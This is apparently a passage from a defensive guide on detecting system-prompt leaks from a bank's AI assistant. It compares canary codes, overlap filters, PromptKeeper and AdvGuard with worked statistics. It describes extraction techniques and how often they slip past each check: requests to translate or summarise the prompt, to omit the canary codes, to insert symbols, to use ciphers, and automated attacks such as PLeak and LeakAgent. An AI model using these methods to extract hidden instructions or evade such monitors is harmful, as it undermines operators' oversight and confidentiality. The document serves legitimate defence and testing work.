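Even a genuine leak alarm doesn't show how much leaked. The reply may contain one line of the bank's prompt or all 3,000 characters. With five different canaries, the bank can see roughly which parts leaked, but it has to compare the reply with the prompt to measure the amount. It should also read the earlier replies in the conversation, because the user may have extracted most of the rules in disguised form before an intact canary appeared.

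The alarm doesn't reveal a motive either. A thief, a curious customer and a web page with hidden instructions can all produce the same match, and in the last case the customer may never have asked for the prompt. The bank shouldn't suspend an account over a single alarm that nobody has examined.

### How often is an alarm right?

The answer depends on how common leaks are. Suppose that 1 per cent of 100,000 conversations leak the prompt, the emission rate is 70 per cent, and 0.1 per cent of harmless conversations set off the alarm:

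| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| No leak | 99 | 98,901 | 99,000 |
| Total | 799 | 99,201 | 100,000 |

Of the 799 alarms, 700 are real, so an alarm is right about 88 per cent of the time. Of the 99,201 conversations without an alarm, 300 contain a leak, so silence lowers the chance of a leak only from 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

With emission rate e and false alarm rate f, an alarm multiplies the odds of a leak by e ÷ f, which is 700 here. A silence multiplies them by (1 − e) ÷ (1 − f), or about 0.3. Reducing false alarms makes an alarm stronger evidence of a leak but hardly affects how much a silence lowers the odds. Only a higher emission rate can make a silence substantially stronger evidence against a leak.

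The same canary gives much less reliable alarms when leaks are rare:

| Conversations that leak | Alarms that are right, at 0.1% false alarms | Alarms that are right, at 0.001% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 41% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 7% | 88% |

An internal assistant whose users rarely want to see its instructions could be in the bottom row. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, its operator would read about fourteen false alarms for each real one.

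These rates apply to whole conversations. If a conversation has ten replies and each can set off a false alarm, the rate per reply has to be about 0.01 per cent to keep the rate per conversation at 0.1 per cent.

### Why silence proves so little

The 70 per cent emission rate assumes that users aren't trying to avoid the canary. If half of those who extract the prompt ask the model to omit any codes, and the canary appears in only 10 per cent of their leaks, the overall emission rate falls to 40 per cent. A conversation without an alarm then has a 0.6 per cent chance of containing a leak. If everyone who extracts the prompt does this, the chance is 0.9 per cent, almost the same as before the check.

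A long silence across many conversations is more informative, but only about leaks that contain the canary. If the bank sees no alarm in a million conversations, it can be fairly confident that the canary appeared in fewer than about three per million. At an emission rate of 70 per cent, that allows for about four leaks. But the log would look the same if a thousand people had extracted the rules without the codes, or if a software update had stopped the canaries from reaching the checker. To rule out such a fault, the bank should regularly send a deliberate leak through the live system and confirm that the alarm goes off.

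Tests can also miss leaks. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, planted secrets in language models and tried all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set for each secret. At least one prompt produced a leak in 30 combinations of a secret and a model version. They calculated that testing only 256 of the prompts, picked at random, would have missed every leak in an expected 41 per cent of these combinations.

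Random testing can miss a leak when only a few prompts work. If ten of the 4,096 prompts leak the secret, a random selection of 256 misses all ten slightly more than half the time. Anyone can confirm a leak by running the successful prompt again, but proving that no prompt leaks is co-NP-complete in general, and every known method for such problems takes exponentially long in the worst case. An operator who finds no leak can therefore report which prompts failed, but not that the secret is safe.

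### Blocking after repeated alarms

One false alarm can happen to anyone, so Xie and colleagues suggest blocking a user only after several alarms within a limited period. If each harmless question has a chance p of setting off an alarm, the chance that a harmless user reaches k alarms in W questions is

chance of a false block = Σ C(W, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(W − i), summed from i = k to W

C(W, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of W. For a user who asks 100 harmless questions, the results are:

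| Alarms before a block | At 0.15% false alarms | At 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 7 | 2 in 3 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 13 |
| 5 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 290 |

At a false alarm rate of 0.15 per cent, the highest that Xie and colleagues measured, blocking after three alarms would still exclude about 49 of 100,000 harmless customers. Blocking after five would probably exclude none. If the rate were 1 per cent, the bank would have to wait for nine alarms to bring each harmless customer's risk of being blocked below one in a million.

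The higher threshold hardly helps someone copying a document store, because CanaryRAG detects ordinary extraction so reliably that a thief triggers three alarms after just over three attempts on average, and five after just over five. If the thief disguises the extraction, a canary check without the second run takes about 13 attempts to reach three alarms. For a system prompt, even one alarm may come too late unless the bank withholds the reply.

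The formula assumes that false alarms are independent, which they probably aren't. A customer who needs a reference number will ask again if the first one doesn't work. Someone who wants every answer in an unusual format may set off CanaryRAG's second run each time. Once a canary is in the conversation, the model can also repeat it in later replies.

How false alarms are spread across users can matter more than the choice of threshold. Suppose 3 in 1,000 harmless users set off an alarm with half their questions and the others never do. The average false alarm rate is still 0.15 per cent, but the users who set off alarms will almost certainly all be over the threshold after 100 questions. The bank would block about six times as many harmless users as the formula predicts. Raising the threshold from three alarms to ten would hardly help, since each of them sets off about 50.

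The bank can check for this by counting alarms per user in its harmless test traffic. It can also treat repeated alarms from the same cause as a single alarm, change the canary after each alarm, and have someone read the conversation before blocking the customer.

### A test plan for the canary

The bank should first write down what counts as a leak and what counts as a match. The first version of *AgentFairBench* named a canary but gave no way to decide whether a model had reproduced it, so the researchers had to add one later. A prompt leak might be defined as a reply that gives the substance of at least one of the prompt's rules, whether or not it contains a canary.

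The bank then leaks the prompt on purpose. It needs to ask for the prompt outright, ask for single rules, translations and summaries, and tell the model to omit or encode the codes. Gakh and Bahsi built their test set by keeping only the requests that had worked, then adding a second technique to each and testing again. The bank has to repeat this on its own model, because a request that works on one model may fail on another. If 2 per cent of requests succeed, the bank needs about 15,000 requests to collect 300 leaks.

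Testers should keep some techniques in reserve while they improve the checker. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), which tests ways to detect stolen credentials, trained one of its detectors without a whole set of encodings and disguises. It also used 50 artificial 20-turn conversations, each with four to eight small leakage attempts. The bank needs similar conversations because a user may extract one rule at a time.

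The bank records a separate emission rate for each combination of model version, canary form and kind of request. A canary might appear in 95 per cent of plain leaks but only 5 per cent of summaries, and an average over all requests would hide that difference. The bank should also record the checker's detection rate separately, because a leak can go undetected either when the model leaves out the canary or when the checker fails to find it.

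The harmless traffic should resemble the bank's own and include requests for random codes, questions about account rules and instructions on how to format the answer. If the true false alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no alarm in n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3 ÷ n, so 3,000 replies without a false alarm support a rate below about 0.1 per cent.

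| What the bank wants to know | Sample it needs |
|---|---|
| An emission rate of around 70%, to within 5 points | 320 leaks |
| Whether one form reaches 80% when another reaches 70% | 290 leaks with each |
| Whether the false alarm rate is below 0.1% | 3,000 harmless replies with no alarm, or 4,750 with one |
| Whether the false alarm rate is below 0.01% | 30,000 harmless replies with no alarm |

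The first, third and fourth rows use 95 per cent confidence. The second gives the bank an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. All four assume independent replies, so 3,000 replies from 50 customers provide less evidence than one reply from each of 3,000 customers.

The bank should report the emission and false alarm rates separately, not as one overall score. One such score, F1, combines the share of attacks that a check catches with the share of its alarms that are right. Gakh and Bahsi had eleven leak requests for every harmless prompt, and they point out that a check that flags everything gets an F1 score of 95.6 per cent on such data. If only 1 per cent of messages were attacks, the same check would score 2 per cent.

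The last part of the test compares the assistant's answers with and without the canary. Xie and colleagues found that the canary barely changed how closely answers matched reference answers, but an answer could match closely and still break a rule. *PromptKeeper* has a more suitable method. It uses GPT-4 to write questions that the assistant would answer differently without its system prompt, and then to rate from 1 to 10 how well each answer follows that prompt. The bank could rate answers from both versions this way, without telling the rating model which version each answer came from. It should also run the version without a canary twice, to see how much the ratings vary by chance.

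All these tests need repeating after every change of model, prompt template or canary wording, and they should run under the same conditions as the live service. When Feng and Stiller ran prompts in batches instead of one at a time, the verdict on whether a model leaked its secret changed in one of 48 cases.

### Comparing the reply with the prompt

A canary check looks for only a few characters in each reply, while overlap matching looks for any long enough piece of the hidden text. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) tested a filter that returned an empty reply whenever the output shared five consecutive words with the prompt. The filter reduced successful extraction by requests for a word-for-word copy to zero on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a smaller model, Vicuna-13B.

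The researchers then asked three models to put a symbol between the words or to encode the text with a simple letter-shifting cipher. The attacks recovered almost nothing from Alpaca-7B, but an average of 35 per cent of prompts from Vicuna-33B and 72 per cent from Llama-2-chat-70B. The larger models followed the instructions better, although none could apply the cipher reliably. All three models are from 2023, and current models are much better at such tasks.

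Overlap matching can still catch a leaked rule after the user has removed the canary, but a canary works better when the user asks the model to put a symbol between words. The symbols break up every five-word sequence that overlap matching could find, but they leave the canary K7QMX2VD9RHTW4PN intact because it counts as one word. A random code may also survive a translation that changes all the words around it.

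False alarms are the main difficulty with overlap. A customer who asks about the transfer limit may get an answer with five words from the rule, and blocking such answers would make the assistant useless. Zhang and colleagues measured how many leaks got past the filter, but not how many harmless answers it blocked. A longer minimum, such as 20 words, would cause fewer false alarms but miss leaks of short rules.

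### *PromptKeeper*'s statistical test

*PromptKeeper*, which its developers published at a conference in 2025, tests whether a reply depends on the system prompt, even if it doesn't copy any of the wording. For each reply, the software calculates

M = average of log Pr(next model token | system prompt, user's message, reply so far)

A model that is copying its prompt can easily predict each next model token. M is about −0.11 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, and about −1.2 if it gives every token a probability of 0.3, as it might in freer writing.

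To prepare the test, the operator collects one set of replies to requests that make the model leak its prompt in various languages, and another set to a general question asked without the prompt. The software fits a bell curve to the values of M in each set. For a new reply, it divides the height of the "leak" curve at that reply's M by the height of the "no leak" curve at the same point, and treats the reply as safe only if the result is below a cutoff.

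*PromptKeeper* sets the cutoff so that about 5 per cent of leaks pass as safe. The paper calls these missed leaks "false positives" because its test starts by assuming that a leak has occurred, so the 5 per cent is not a false alarm rate.

The tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with 79 real system prompts from OpenAI's store of custom chatbots. On Llama with no defence, direct requests recovered text with a word-overlap score of 56.3 out of 100. With *PromptKeeper*, the score was 13.2, close to the 12.6 for a model with no system prompt.

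A second attack used only ordinary questions, such as what the assistant could help with, and reconstructed the prompt from 64 answers. A canary would miss this attack because the answers don't have to copy any of the prompt's text. *PromptKeeper* lowered the attack's score from 33.6 to 24.5, compared with 22.0 for a model without a prompt.

When *PromptKeeper* detects a leak, it generates a new reply using a dummy prompt with only general instructions. If it refused instead, an attacker who had made the model repeat a guessed prompt would learn that the guess was right. But after a false alarm, the customer gets an answer generated without the bank's rules. The method also needs probabilities that many commercial models don't provide. And it averages over the whole reply, so one leaked rule in a long harmless answer might have little effect on M, while a canary in that rule would still set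 off an alarm.

*The Model's Tell* (2026) also uses a model's probabilities, but it looks for signs of an attack before the model writes anything. Its better version ranked a random attack above a random harmless request at least 94% of the time on each of the eleven models tested. This result doesn't show how many false alarms an operator would get at a given setting.

### Monitoring the questions with AdvGuard

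Some checks examine only the user's messages. In Gakh and Bahsi's experiment, the tool LLM Guard detected 99.9 per cent of leak requests this way but also flagged 12.7 per cent of harmless prompts. If 1 per cent of the bank's messages were leak requests, only about 7 per cent of the messages it flagged would be leak requests.

AdvGuard, which Nayan and colleagues developed, also considers how a user's messages relate to each other. It works in three stages:

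1. A small language model rates each message from 0 to 1 for signs of prompt extraction, and AdvGuard blocks those above 0.8.
2. The software links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one, if they are similar enough. It looks for groups with unusually many or strong links, which can form when someone keeps rephrasing the same request.
3. A neural network examines how the links in such a group are arranged, and decides whether it looks like an attack or an ordinary conversation.

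In tests where one message in ten was an attack, AdvGuard detected 91 to 100 per cent of attacks, with false alarm rates of up to 3.4 per cent. When attacks were hidden in longer conversations, it detected all of them and flagged 1.3 to 3.4 per cent of harmless messages. If 1 per cent of messages were attacks and the false alarm rate were 3.4 per cent, only about 23 per cent of AdvGuard's alarms would be for real attacks, even if it detected every attack.

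The bank's most likely leak is also the hardest for AdvGuard to detect, because a customer can get the whole prompt with one request. The second and third stages apply only to groups of at least 30 messages, so detection depends on the first stage. That stage alone detected at least 95 per cent of attacks in one set of tests but only 69 per cent in another, which used long conversations.

Nayan and colleagues also tested three of these methods against two automated attacks. PLeak searches for effective requests on a substitute model, and LeakAgent trains a language model to write them. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5. "Whole prompt" is the share of attempts that recovered the full text, and "shared wording" is a score from 0 to 1.

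| Defence | PLeak: whole prompt | PLeak: shared wording | LeakAgent: whole prompt | LeakAgent: shared wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 0.97 | 98% | 0.94 |
| Overlap filter | 29% | 0.66 | 33% | 0.66 |
| *PromptKeeper* | 1% | 0.26 | 3% | 0.34 |
| AdvGuard | 2% | 0.23 | 9% | 0.52 |

AdvGuard and *PromptKeeper* both did far better than the overlap filter, but much of a prompt can still leak even when the full text rarely does. Against LeakAgent, AdvGuard let the full text through in 9 per cent of cases, yet the recovered texts still shared much of the prompt's wording. The comparison didn't include a canary, and its other three models were also small or old.

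AdvGuard doesn't depend on what the model writes, so it can stop a request to paraphrase the prompt, translate it or repeat it without the codes, but it can't tell whether an attack succeeded. It also misses instructions that reach the model through a document or a tool, and attackers who spread their questions over several accounts. A canary can catch both if the model repeats it.

### Which check to add first

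| Check | Leaks it can catch that a canary misses | Leaks a canary can catch that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Copied rules without a canary | Copied text with symbols between the words, some translations |
| *PromptKeeper* | Paraphrases, translations, clues in ordinary answers | Short leaks in long replies, leaks from models that don't provide probabilities |
| AdvGuard | Suspicious requests for leaks in any form | Leaks caused by documents or tools, single requests that look harmless |

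A canary is also the only one of these that can trace a leaked prompt on a website to a conversation.

Overlap matching is the easiest addition for the bank because it needs neither probabilities nor another model. After a canary alarm, even a short overlap elsewhere in the reply would help confirm a real leak. Without an alarm, the checker could require an overlap of 20 consecutive words, so that ordinary answers seldom trigger it. The bank would have to adjust that starting number using the same leaks and harmless replies with which it tests the canary.
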